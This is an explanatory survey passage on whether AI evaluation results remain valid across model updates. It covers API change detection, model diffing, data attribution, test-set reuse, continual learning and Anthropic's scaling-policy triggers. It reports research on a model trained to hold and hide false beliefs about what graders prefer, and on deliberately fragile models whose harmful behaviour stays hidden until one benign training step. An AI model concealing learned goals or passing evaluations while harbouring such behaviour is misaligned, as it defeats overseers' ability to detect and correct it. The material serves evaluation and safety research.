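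Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach return token probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that searches for prompts where the two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable. A tiny change to the weights can then determine which one the model outputs. With five such prompts, the method detected a single fine-tuning step with an AUC of 0.87. The paper also proves that, as the randomness in choosing tokens approaches zero, a prompt with one clearly most likely first token reveals almost nothing about a small change.

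These tests are useful when nobody has announced a change, for example when a provider replaces the model that an evaluator uses as a grader. A developer who has just fine-tuned a model already knows that it changed, and the tests don't show which behaviours to check. A negative result is also weak evidence. Anthropic's routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests, so a test that sent ten requests would have had a 92% chance of missing it.

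The result about undecided prompts suggests that an evaluator who stored the old version's answer probabilities should start with the test items where the top two answers were closest, since a small change is most likely to flip those. Ordering the tests this way requires no extra model runs, but it doesn't help if the update has made the model confidently wrong on questions it used to answer correctly.

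### What a small divergence guarantees

A developer who has both versions can measure how far apart they are. Let P(y) be the probability that the old version gives the whole response y to a prompt, and Q(y) the probability that the new version does. The KL divergence is

*D = average of ln(P(y) / Q(y)) over the old version's responses.*

The unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms. To estimate D, the developer runs the new version over stored responses and adds up the log-probabilities of their tokens. This takes less time than generating new responses and needs no grader.

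Pinsker's inequality turns D into a limit on any failure rate:

*|new failure rate − old failure rate| ≤ √(D/2).*

The limit holds for every definition of failure, including ones nobody has thought to test, if the mix of prompts stays the same. But it is loose. If D is 0.01 nats for a whole response, the limit still allows the failure rate to rise by up to about 7 percentage points.

A rise that large is possible only when the old rate was near 50%. For a failure that the old version never produced, a sharper calculation shows that the new rate is at most 1 − e^(−D), which is about 1% when D is 0.01. That limit is still ten times too high to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000. Suppose the new version behaves exactly like the old one 99% of the time and gives dangerous instructions the other 1%. Each old response is then 1% less probable than before, which makes D about 0.01.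 The developer can tell that the stored responses have lost 1% of their probability, but not which responses have become more probable.

To keep the rate of such a new failure below 1 in 1,000, D must be at most about 0.001 nats for the whole response, or 0.000002 nats per token for a 500-token response. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token, which may look small in a report on a compressed model, adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens and puts the upper limit on the failure rate above 99%.

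A developer can use the same probabilities to estimate the new version's score from old graded responses, without generating or grading new ones. If the new version is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to give a certain response, that response's grade counts 1.2 times in the new average. But the estimate leaves out any kind of response missing from the old version's sample, and for long responses a few very large ratios can dominate the average.

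### Reading the change from inside the model

Model diffing compares the internal workings of two versions of a model to find out what an update changed. One approach looks for **features**, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to recognisable concepts, such as recipes or legal language. A **crosscoder** is a separate network that learns one set of features for both versions from their activations on the same text. Each feature has two vectors, one for rebuilding each version's activations.

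*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) divides the length of the old version's vector by the sum of the two vectors' lengths. A result near 0.5 means the versions share the feature, and a result near 0 means only the new version uses it. An evaluator can then read the texts that activate the new features and choose tests on the same subjects.

Training the dictionary takes a lot of computation. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used 100 million pairs of activations for each comparison between models of different designs. That is about a hundred times the number of tokens in a million-token test suite, so for many evaluators, running the suite would take less computation.

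The dictionary can also label old features as new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes two ways this happens. The dictionary's training penalty can shrink a feature's vector for the old version to zero because the feature is weaker there, or the dictionary can represent the same concept in the old version through other features. Even a real difference may not come from the update's training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a method that introduces the new data and the new model to the dictionary at separate stages, so that researchers can tell their effects apart.

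#### Activation differences

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler method that needs no dictionary. The team ran the old and new versions of a model on 10,000 random texts and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these averages into words, and also amplified them and added them to the new model's activations while it generated text. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats through training on lists of numbers. When they asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist and amplified the difference, it began writing about "cozy cat coffee".

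Minder and colleagues gave these results to GPT-5, let it send five prompts to both versions of the model, and asked it what the fine-tuning was for. GPT-5 identified the broad aim for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models, compared with 39% when it had 50 prompts but no activation results. From the activation results alone, it detected the bad training data or unusual behaviour in three of the test set's six models with emergent misalignment.

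Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their laboratory models were unusually easy to read, because all the training examples for each one shared a theme and the model had learned to favour that theme in every context. When they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, GPT-5's average grade for identifying the aim never rose above 2 out of 5. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Commercial updates often combine many kinds of data, so the 91% is a poor guide to how well the method would work on them.

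#### Differences in token scores

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that each version gives to possible next tokens. At every position in a collection of ordinary texts, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then finds the tokens that appear most often across these lists. The recommended settings use 1,000 texts of 30 tokens, so each version processes only 30,000 tokens. When the fine-tuning data was mixed with ordinary text, the method found more relevant tokens than activation differences did at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data.

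They also tried it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI graders prefer, and then to hide them. One belief was that graders like chocolate in recipes, even where it doesn't belong. The most frequent tokens were related to at least a third of the beliefs, and included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language.

This is impressive for a search that uses so little compute, but it may have missed up to two thirds of what the model had learned. The choice of text also matters. Spanish text revealed a belief about colour words in Spanish answers, and mathematics problems revealed another about expressing probabilities as odds. Kocher and colleagues could also compare the tokens with the list of beliefs. An evaluator who saw only "aluminum" and "calcium" would still have to work out that the model might now add atomic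 numbers to its answers. The researchers recommend the method as a first step in an audit.

#### The weight difference itself

An evaluator can also examine the change in the weights instead of the text. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes a fine-tuned model describe what its fine-tuning changed. The paper tests this on models with hidden behaviours. An evaluator can use the description to choose tests, but the description is a model's output and can be wrong or incomplete.

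For a low-rank update, an evaluator can use simple arithmetic on the weight difference to decide which test items to run first. If the only change is to add uvᵀ to one matrix, that matrix's output for an input x changes in proportion to v·x. An evaluator who has stored the activations entering the matrix can calculate v·x for every token of every item and start with the items that have the largest absolute values. If v·x is exactly zero for all of an item's tokens, including those of the stored answer, the update can't have changed the result. In practice the values are almost never exactly zero, and later layers can turn a small difference into a different answer.

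### Predicting the change from the training data

When an update changes the training data, the developer can try to predict its effects from the data. An **influence function** measures how much an output would change if training gave one example slightly more or less weight. To predict the effect of removing 20 examples, the developer adds up their influences and reverses the sign.

For large networks, researchers long had to approximate these influences, often with poor results. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculate them exactly by working backwards through every step of the training run. To test this, they removed random sets of 1% of the training examples, retrained, and compared the predicted and actual losses on test items. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA.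 Earlier methods reached about 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma.

The predictions were less accurate when Ilyas and Engstrom removed up to 20% of the data, because the method assumes that effects add up. Adding an entire fine-tuning set may depart even further from that assumption. Training also has to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, which can require adjusting the usual procedure. The retraining has to repeat the original random choices, such as the order of the examples. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that randomness in training makes comparisons with retrained models less reliable. Even a perfect prediction of the loss doesn't show whether an answer will pass or fail.

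The amount of computation is the larger problem. For each test item, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as the training run, so a suite of 500 items would take the equivalent of 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. Training the new version once and running the suite takes far less. MAGIC makes more sense for a developer who wants to compare many possible deletions, because one calculation for an item covers every set of examples the developer might remove.

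Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation needed by calculating influences for combinations of test items. One calculation is enough for the average loss over the whole suite, but finding the effect on each item takes many more. For a model with 92 million parameters and 500 test items, 500 calculations gave an average correlation of 0.995 with the results of retraining. The correlation fell to 0.55 with 100 calculations and 0.39 with 50. The reduction in computation therefore comes mostly from giving up information about which items changed.

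*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) gives a method for predicting a model's outputs after training data is removed, to within a chosen error ε and with a chosen small probability of failure. The method assumes a form of stability that Gunn tested only on a very small model, microgpt. Preparation takes longer than ordinary training by a factor that grows as 1/ε², and each prediction takes longer than running the model by a similar factor. If ε is 0.01, that factor is about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, so although the method avoids retraining, its predictions take far longer than the test runs they would replace.

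Other methods look for likely side effects before any fine-tuning and do not aim for accuracy on individual items. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicted a rate of 23.2% for one unintended behaviour in a Qwen model. This was well below the 63.4% measured after fine-tuning, but keyword and semantic searches had found no risk at all. On a smaller Qwen model, the method took 449 seconds of GPU time for that task, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning.

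A language model can also read the new data and suggest what to test. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) gives a judge model only the dataset and asks it to list likely changes in behaviour, most probable first, in enough detail to test. This takes little work, but the data must contain clues that the judge can recognise. For example, a list of random numbers from a teacher model with a preference for cats would probably look harmless to the judge.

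### Skipping a test or running it first

An evaluator can safely skip a test item only with proof that the update can't have changed the item's result, or with a known and acceptably small chance that it did. A detector that finds no change provides neither unless someone has measured how often it misses such changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* points out that none of the earlier studies of drift it reviews states the smallest change its measurements could detect. Even a miss rate measured on laboratory models may not apply to the next commercial update.

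If both versions always choose the most probable token, the evaluator can confirm that an answer is unchanged without generating it again. The evaluator gives the new version the prompt and the stored answer, and checks in one pass whether each stored token is still the most probable. If every token is, including the one that ends the answer, the new version would generate the same answer and the old grade still applies. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, $3 per million tokens read and $12 per million generated, checking an answer token costs a quarter as much as generating it.

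This check still runs the new version on every item, so the compute it needs grows with the size of the suite, not the update. It also needs deterministic inference, and it helps mainly with short answers, which are more likely to stay identical.

The weaker inference, that something changed here and the evaluator should test it first, has much better support. It can let the evaluator test fewer items even if the detector is unreliable. Suppose an update flips the results on 4% of the items in a large suite, and a detector flags a tenth of the items, which contain 80% of the flips. The flip rate is then 32% among flagged items and about 0.9% among the others. To measure the change in score to within 1 percentage point, a random sample needs about 1,540 items. If the evaluator samples flagged items more heavily and weights the results to correct for this, about 770 items are enough, including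 about 310 flagged ones.

If the detector is useless and both groups flip at 4%, the estimate is still unbiased. Its margin widens to about 1.7 points, but the evaluator can see the problem in the results and run more items. This works only because the evaluator keeps sampling items the detector didn't flag. Skipping them would cut another 460 runs but miss a fifth of the flips.

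## Do test results hold over a series of updates?

The two updates to GPT-6 Luna in October 2026 came 22 days apart. At that pace, a model goes through about 50 updates in three years. Most methods for reusing test results handle one update at a time, and their guarantees weaken over a series of updates. Two versions that behave identically can respond very differently to the same further training. Changes that each look harmless can add up. A developer who keeps using the same test items also gradually fits the system to them.

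### Same behaviour before an update, different behaviour after it

A network with two weights that computes f(x) = w₂w₁x gives the same output for every input whether both weights are 1 or w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1, because the product of the weights is 1 in both cases. No test based only on outputs can distinguish these two versions.

Now the developer fine-tunes both versions on a single example with input 1 and correct output 2. The loss is half the squared error, and the step size is 0.1. Both versions are off by 1, and the effect of changing one weight is proportional to the other weight, so one training step increases each weight by 0.1 times the other.

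| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before the step (w₁, w₂) | 1, 1 | 10, 0.1 |
| Output before the step | 1 | 1 |
| Weights after the step | 1.1, 1.1 | 10.01, 1.1 |
| Output after the step | 1.21 | 11.01 |

The first version moves slightly towards the target, while the second goes far past it. Among other pairs of weights with a product of 1, 3.13 and 0.32 give almost exactly 2, and 100 and 0.01 give about 1,001.

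So in the re-evaluation problem, the old results E(S) and the update Δ don't determine the new results E(S + Δ), even if E(S) covers every possible input. An incremental method also needs the original system S itself, so that it can run the updated system or examine the weights.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, proved that harmful behaviour can stay hidden in the same way. They start from a list of forbidden pairs, each made up of an input and an output that the model must not give in response. They call a model aligned if it produces none of these pairs. It is robust to an update if it stays aligned after one training step on the update's data, whatever the step size. Under mild conditions, they proved three things for any list of forbidden pairs and any update data:

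- An aligned model may not be robust to the update.
- No evaluation based only on inputs and outputs can certify that a model is robust, even with unlimited tests.
- There is no upper limit on how many forbidden outputs one training step can release, and the number can grow in proportion to the number of hidden parameters.

The proof generalises the two-weight example. Multiplying one layer by an invertible matrix and the next layer by its inverse leaves every output unchanged, just as the factors 10 and 0.1 cancel out. But the matrix affects how training changes the weights, and for some choice of matrix, the next training step makes the model produce a forbidden output. The theorem shows that such fragile models exist, but it does not show that they are common.

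#### Tests on language models

Bakman and colleagues then built fragile versions of two small language models to see whether this could happen in practice. They tested honesty, privacy, and how safely the models respond to harmful requests. The update was a single training step on 32 harmless examples. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Version | Safe answers to harmful requests | Correct answers to trivia questions | Private facts revealed |
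|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before the step | 97.5% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Original, after a step on general instructions | 97.3% | 58.2% | 0% |
| Fragile, before the step | 95.4% | 54.9% | 0% |
| Fragile, after a step on general instructions | 8.5% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Fragile, after a step on school mathematics | 92.3% | 54.9% | 0% |

Bakman and colleagues also measured how much hidden behaviour a model can hold by counting how many random sequences the same Llama model could conceal until the next training step, using LoRA changes of rank 2 to 16. The number rose roughly in proportion to the rank. They conclude that larger models can hide more, but they varied the number of trainable weights in one model and did not compare models of different sizes.

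They made these models fragile on purpose, and say they have not shown that such fragility arises in ordinary training. The original models barely changed after the same step. Milder forms, such as misbehaviour after many harmless updates, may arise naturally. That would fit the side effects other researchers have found in fine-tuning. For now, the extreme case mainly matters to developers who build on a model from a source they don't trust.

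The most direct way to detect the problem is to apply the update and test the result. The theorem shows only that the old version's good results don't justify skipping that test. A developer who wants a warning in advance can apply trial updates to a copy and test it after each one, but the trial data has to resemble the real update's data. In the table, testing after a step on school mathematics reveals almost nothing about a model that fails nearly completely after a step on general instructions.

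The other option is to look inside the model. In the two-weight example, the output after the step depends on the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 for the first version and about 100 for the second. Bakman and colleagues call for evaluations of this kind but don't provide one for language models.

More thorough testing of outputs might also help, because the fragile language models weren't exact copies of the originals. But the differences could lead a developer to choose the fragile version. Before the update, the fragile version of the other model, Mistral-7B, gave safe answers to 94.8% of one set of harmful requests, compared with 85.2% for the original.

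### Small changes that add up

Suppose each of 50 updates flips the outcome of at most 1% of the items in a test suite, compared with the version just before it. After all 50, up to half the items may have a different outcome from the version that the developer first evaluated. If half the items had changed and every change was a regression, a score of 80% would have fallen to 30%. The overall change could also be close to zero, if the same few unstable items kept flipping back and forth. The developer can't tell from the 50 flip rates alone which has happened.

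A developer therefore needs to compare each new version with the last one that was fully evaluated, not with the version just before it. Wei and Liu's interval certificates already work this way, so they don't weaken as updates accumulate.

Statisticians call this kind of gradual decline "bio-creep". The term comes from drug trials in which each new drug only had to be not much worse than the previous one. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for a diagnostic model that correctly identified about 79% of sick patients and 79% of healthy ones. The simulated manufacturer kept proposing changes that made one of these rates 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which rate got worse.

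One approval rule compared each proposal with the last approved version and allowed one rate to fall by up to 5 points if the other improved. Over 200 time steps, it approved about nine changes, and both rates fell to about 72%. A stricter rule compared each proposal with every version approved so far. It approved about one change, and both rates stayed at 78%.

Comparing updates only with the first version can also fail. In another simulation, the original model was weak, with both rates at about 70%. The proposals improved for a while, then alternated between getting worse and getting better. A rule that compared them only with the original approved most of the proposals that made the model worse, because they were still better than the original. The final rates were 75%, compared with 80% under the stricter rule. After a real improvement, the developer should therefore run a new full evaluation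 and use the improved version as the reference. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the system comprehensively every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

#### When the old results stop saving work

Comparing a system with a fixed reference version takes more runs as more of its results differ from the reference. Suppose the score stays at 80%, and with each update 0.5% of the items change from pass to fail and another 0.5% from fail to pass, chosen at random from the items passing and failing at the time. After one update, results differ from the reference on 1% of the items, and measuring the change in score to within 1 point takes about 380 runs. After 10 updates, they differ on 8.7% of the items, and the same measurement takes about 3,300 runs.

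After 22 updates, 16% of the items differ and the comparison takes about 6,200 runs. Measuring the new version's score from scratch with the same precision takes just as many, so the stored results no longer save any runs. A developer could do another full evaluation at this point instead of at a fixed interval.

Errors in the approval tests also add up. If each test has a 5% chance of letting a harmful update through, the chance that at least one of 50 harmful updates gets through is 92%. Statistical methods can spread a limited allowance for error over the whole series. But *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that their guarantee holds only if the data always comes from the same distribution.

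Patients and users change over time, and the best model can change with them. When Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated this, their stricter rule sometimes approved a model that was only temporarily better. The approved models averaged about 69% on both rates over the whole period, compared with 71% when the model was never updated.

### Systems that learn while people use them

All these comparisons assume that a system has distinct versions. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an article by Fazl Barez, describes a coding assistant whose weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. The evaluation before release applies only to the weights the assistant had at that time. If users often object when it refuses a request, and most of them have a legitimate reason, the assistant may learn to refuse less often,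 even though nobody attacked it or decided to change it.

Barez suggests limiting how far a system may drift from its evaluated state, keeping detailed logs of what it learns, and re-evaluating it automatically when it drifts too far. None of these ideas is fully developed. Limiting drift requires a way to measure it, and the distance between two sets of weights is a poor predictor of how behaviour differs. Measuring behaviour directly requires running tests, and the system might learn from them how to pass.

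Frontier models didn't yet learn this way on a large scale when Barez wrote in January 2026, but weaker forms were already common. Many chatbots store memories of past conversations, which changes the deployment context but not the weights, so each user's copy develops differently. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue that nobody can fully test every copy after every change. They propose studying trajectories, the paths a system's behaviour may take as it learns.

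Before release, evaluators would put copies of the system through long series of simulated conversations, some with hostile users. At regular intervals they would test each copy with learning paused, so that it doesn't learn from the tests. The results would show how often ordinary use leads to bad behaviour, and how easily an attacker could cause it. They would also provide training data for a monitor that predicts how a live copy will change from its current state and next inputs.

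This would replace many separate evaluations with one large evaluation before release and a prediction for each copy. But the predictions work only if similar copies with similar experiences stay similar. If each step increases the difference between two copies by 10%, the difference will be about 117 times as large after 50 steps. A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and the simulated conversations may never lead to the dangerous one. Testing more copies can't prove that the predictions will always work, though a single diverging pair is enough to show that they can fail.

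Because small changes can add up over many updates, Pacchiardi and colleagues want developers to look for learning methods in which the effects of earlier updates shrink over time. If each update changes behaviour by at most 1% and also halves the effect of every earlier update, the total change stays below 2%, however many updates follow. They also suggest pausing or reversing the learning when a monitor can no longer predict how the system will change. They report no experiments, so it's unclear how well such monitors would work on a commercial chatbot.

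#### The order and timing of updates

The number of updates is a poor guide to their effect. In *Beyond Update Counts*, Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied models that change their own weights or memory before or while they answer questions. They divided the layers of a 760-million-parameter model into four groups. One group updated at every opportunity, and the others at every second, fourth and eighth. All 24 ways of assigning these rates to the groups give the same total number of updates, but accuracy on 6,000 retrieval questions ranged from 19.7% to 34.2% depending on the assignment.

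Zhao and colleagues proved that the number of updates of each type determines the final state only if the order of the updates never matters. Order does matter if one update adds 1 to a number and another doubles it, since 3 becomes 8 if the addition comes first and 7 if the doubling does. The order of training steps usually affects the result too.

However, if two copies start the same and go through the same updates in the same order, an evaluator can test one and reuse the results for the other. Zhao and colleagues compared 1,600 such pairs, and in every pair the two copies ended in identical states.

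They also proved a limit on how much accuracy can differ between two update schedules. If the schedules lead to different updates before a share s of the questions, and the same updates in the same order before the rest, their accuracy can differ by at most s. On a set of 1,954 questions, swapping certain update rates changed the update history of only one question, so accuracy could change by at most 0.05 percentage points. The measured change was zero in all six comparisons. An evaluator can calculate this limit before running any tests, as long as the log includes everything that can affect an answer.

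A test immediately after an update can miss damage that appears later or elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues used LoRA to teach models new facts in six settings. In all six, the models passed the test of immediate learning but failed the tests of remembering the facts after later edits and leaving unrelated answers unchanged. With another editing method, ROME, the models kept the facts in all 13 settings but never passed the test on unrelated answers. This kind of damage isn't inevitable, since a third method, AlphaEdit, passed every test in a sequence of eight edits.

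### Tests that wear out

Developers usually try several updates, look at the scores and keep the best one. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompt edits on the same 500 items. Each edit flips 4% of the items, and none of them changes how well the system works in general. The standard error of each change in score is about 0.9 points, so the best of the 20 edits will typically raise the score by about 1.7 points by chance. If the developer keeps that edit and repeats the process four more times, the score may rise by about 8 points even though the system is no better.

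This is a particular problem for incremental evaluation, which saves work by reusing the same items. New items would give an unbiased score, but the old version has no stored results for them.

Reusing a test set can let worse models through even when the developer never sees the scores. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who learned only whether each update had passed. The starting model was already the best possible, so every update made it worse. The developer changed one part of the model at a time and, whenever a change passed, pushed further in the same direction. With 50 updates and a test set of 100 cases, at least one worse model passed an uncorrected test in 75% of the simulations. The test also indicated that the model's AUC (its chance of ranking a positive case above a negative one) had risen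 by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

The simplest correction is to require stronger evidence for each approval. But the developer can choose each update based on all the earlier verdicts, so a series of 15 pass-or-fail tests could involve any of 32,767 different comparisons. If these share an overall error allowance of 10% equally, each gets 0.0003%.

This correction is safe but wasteful. In a simulation with 800 test cases and mostly beneficial updates, it approved only two updates on average, while the best method approved 5.5. The best method passes the error allowance from each approved update on to later tests, and accounts for how closely the updates resemble a plan the developer wrote in advance. In the simulation with the harmful updates, all the corrected methods kept the chance of a bad approval to the intended 10%.

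#### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a way to answer many more questions from one test set. The developer can use one set of data freely, but can check results against a second set, the holdout, only through a program. For each check, the program compares the averages on the two sets. If they are close, the program confirms only that. If they are far apart, the developer has fitted the system too closely to the first set, and the program returns an estimate with random noise added.

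The guarantee comes from differential privacy. Because no single holdout item has much effect on the program's answers, the developer can't learn enough about individual items to exploit them. With n holdout items, the number of questions the program can answer reliably grows exponentially in n, as long as the number of times the developer overfits grows no faster than n². Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can reliably answer more than about n² questions from an adversary.

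An AI developer could use this method by tuning prompts on a public test suite and keeping a private one as the holdout. The main drawback is the amount of data required. According to Feng, Pennello and colleagues, methods of this kind need extremely large test sets before their theoretical guarantees apply, which is one reason they developed their own method for small medical datasets.

#### The Ladder

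*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a simpler method for competitions in which teams repeatedly submit models to improve their leaderboard rank. The organiser announces a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Suppose the margin is 1 point and a team's best score is 80%. The organiser announces 80% again for a model that scores 80.6%, and 81% for one that scores 81.3%. With this margin, the announced score can rise only about 100 times, however many models the team submits, so the team learns little about the test items.

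For k submissions and n test items, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(kn) / n)^(1/3). With ordinary rounded scores, the error can grow as the square root of k. With 10,000 test items, an increase from 100 to 10,000 submissions raises the upper bound on the Ladder's error by about 10%, while the error of ordinary rounded scores can grow tenfold.

The Ladder suits a competition better than a safety evaluation, because it tracks only the best result so far. If an update lowers the score from 80% to 60%, the Ladder still returns 80%. A developer could reject every update that doesn't produce a new best score, but would then also reject harmless updates that were never meant to raise the score.

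#### How large the effect is in practice

The most alarming results come from simulated developers who set out to exploit the test. Blum and Hardt also attacked the ordinary scoring system of Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, and found that its accuracy fell rapidly as submissions increased. But they found little overfitting in the real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The errors on the public leaderboard were mostly within the range expected from chance, and the Ladder would not have produced a significantly different leaderboard.

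One competition is limited evidence, and Blum and Hardt mention numerous complaints on Kaggle's forums about inflated scores. Most developers aren't trying to fool their own tests, and a few updates a month reveal much less about the test than an organised attack would. The risk is greater when a program tries thousands of prompts automatically and keeps whichever scores highest, because it searches for weaknesses in the test items much as an attacker would, even if nobody intends to cheat.

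### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

The theory of dynamic algorithms has a similar distinction. An **oblivious adversary** fixes the whole series of updates in advance, while an **adaptive adversary** chooses each update after seeing the algorithm's earlier outputs. *Separations between Oblivious and Adaptive Adversaries for Natural Dynamic Graph Problems* (Bernstein, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of how much this difference can matter, and the example also applies to a test suite.

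Suppose a system fails 1,000 items. The developer fixes them one at a time, and after each fix the evaluator has to name an item that still fails, if there is one. If the developer decides the order of the fixes in advance, the evaluator can name a remaining item at random, keep naming it until the developer fixes it, and then pick another at random. On average, the developer will fix the named item only seven or eight times. If the developer always fixes the item that the evaluator has just named, this happens 1,000 times.

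Bernstein and colleagues found large gaps of this kind in ordinary graph problems too. In one problem, an algorithm must maintain a group of unlinked nodes that can't be enlarged, while new links keep appearing. The time per change grows only as a power of log n against an oblivious adversary, but it must grow as a power of n against an adaptive one, under a hypothesis about how fast tables of zeros and ones can be multiplied. Their similar result for groups of fully linked nodes assumed that 3SUM or APSP was hard, so it lost its support in October 2026.

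An adaptive adversary has no advantage when only one output is correct, because that output reveals nothing about the algorithm's random choices. Safe test selection is similar. When the online shop fixes its shipping calculator, the 30 tests that used the calculator are the ones to rerun, whatever the developer knows about earlier results. The result for the whole suite is still correct, although the suite may have become less representative of real customers.

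A random sample is more vulnerable, because a developer who knows which items are in it can improve performance on those items and neglect the rest. The evaluator can prevent this by drawing a new sample from a large pool after the update is final. If the pool holds 50,000 stored results, each paired comparison on 1,540 items uses about 3% of it. The pool still becomes less useful as the developer sees more of it, so the evaluator has to keep adding items. Feng, Emerson and Simon avoided reuse in their 2019 simulations by testing each proposed model only on patients whose data arrived after the proposal.

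## When do developers and regulators require a new evaluation?

AI companies change their systems more often than they can test them in full, so they need rules for when to test again. Every such rule relies on a measure of the update's size, such as the computing power used to make it, the time since the last test or a senior employee's judgement. Most of the companies' formal rules cover only severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

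### Anthropic's fourfold rule

From May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to compare each model with the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment of dangerous capabilities. A new assessment was due in either of two cases:

- The model's results on automated tests in risky fields had improved as much as they would from a fourfold increase in "effective compute".
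- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

Below both limits, "no further testing is necessary", but the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could still order an assessment.

Effective compute measures computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. Doubling the computing power and using a method that gets twice as much out of each calculation raises effective compute fourfold. Anthropic planned to estimate it from test results, as the extra computing power the older model would have needed to do equally well. The six-month limit covered improvements this estimate missed, including better prompts and agent scaffolds. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no way to measure the effect of these improvements, so two months of intensive fine-tuning counted for less towards the limit than six months with little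 development.

Small changes could not add up indefinitely under this rule, because each new version was compared with the last fully assessed model. The rule also depended on a safety margin. Evaluators had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold even with foreseeable improvements, and they had to forecast its results in the next round of tests. If a model was only just below a threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. Unlike Wei and Liu's interval certificates, which are proved, this margin rested on informal forecasts.

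The assessment measured what someone could make the model do. Evaluators tested versions without safety training and fine-tuned them to refuse less. A later update to the model's refusals should therefore have little effect on the result, which makes it easier to reuse than a result about the model's normal behaviour.

Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4.1, which it released in August 2025, 75 days after Opus 4. In an addendum to the Opus 4 system card (a developer's public report on a model's tests), the company explained that the new model had reached neither limit, so the policy did not require a new comprehensive assessment. Anthropic kept the stricter safeguards it had adopted for Opus 4 and voluntarily ran automated tests to check its assumptions.

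### From fixed limits to judgement

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped both limits. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones, and may analyse similar models together. Under the February version, it also had to publish a discussion whenever it publicly deployed a model that it judged "significantly more capable" than any in the latest report. If it determined that an internal model posed significant extra risks, it had 30 days to do the same.

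The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors' models posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve it. But *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that a Risk Report can't block a release, whatever it concludes. The trigger therefore leads to an explanation, but not necessarily to new tests or a delay.

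People soon disagreed about what the new trigger meant. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally on February 24, 2026, the day the policy took effect, and published its risk analysis on April 7, when it announced the model. Selected partner companies had received access weeks before the announcement. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos when…*, argues that this early access probably counted as public deployment, which would have made the risk analysis due at once. One commenter thought "public deployment" more naturally meant access for the general public.

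The internal deadline was even less clear. Anthropic had described the overall risk from Mythos as very low but higher than for previous models, and the policy didn't define how large an increase was "significant". It also set no deadline for the determination that started the 30-day period, so a company could delay the analysis by taking longer to decide that it was necessary.

In May 2026, version 3.3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* revised the rules on these extra publications, which the company calls off-cycle updates. Version 3.4, from July, requires a separate analysis when Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, whether in a Risk Report, a system card or another document. A series of slightly better models, each with its own system card, might therefore never trigger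 an off-cycle update, although the next Risk Report would cover them. For internal models, the 30 days still start only when Anthropic makes its determination.

Anthropic also reuses evidence from earlier models. In its *Risk Report* (2026), it argues partly from experience with those models that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. That experience is reasonable supporting evidence if the company trains new models in similar ways, but weaker if the methods have changed. The report also relies on an alignment assessment and an analysis of the current models' training processes.

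### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

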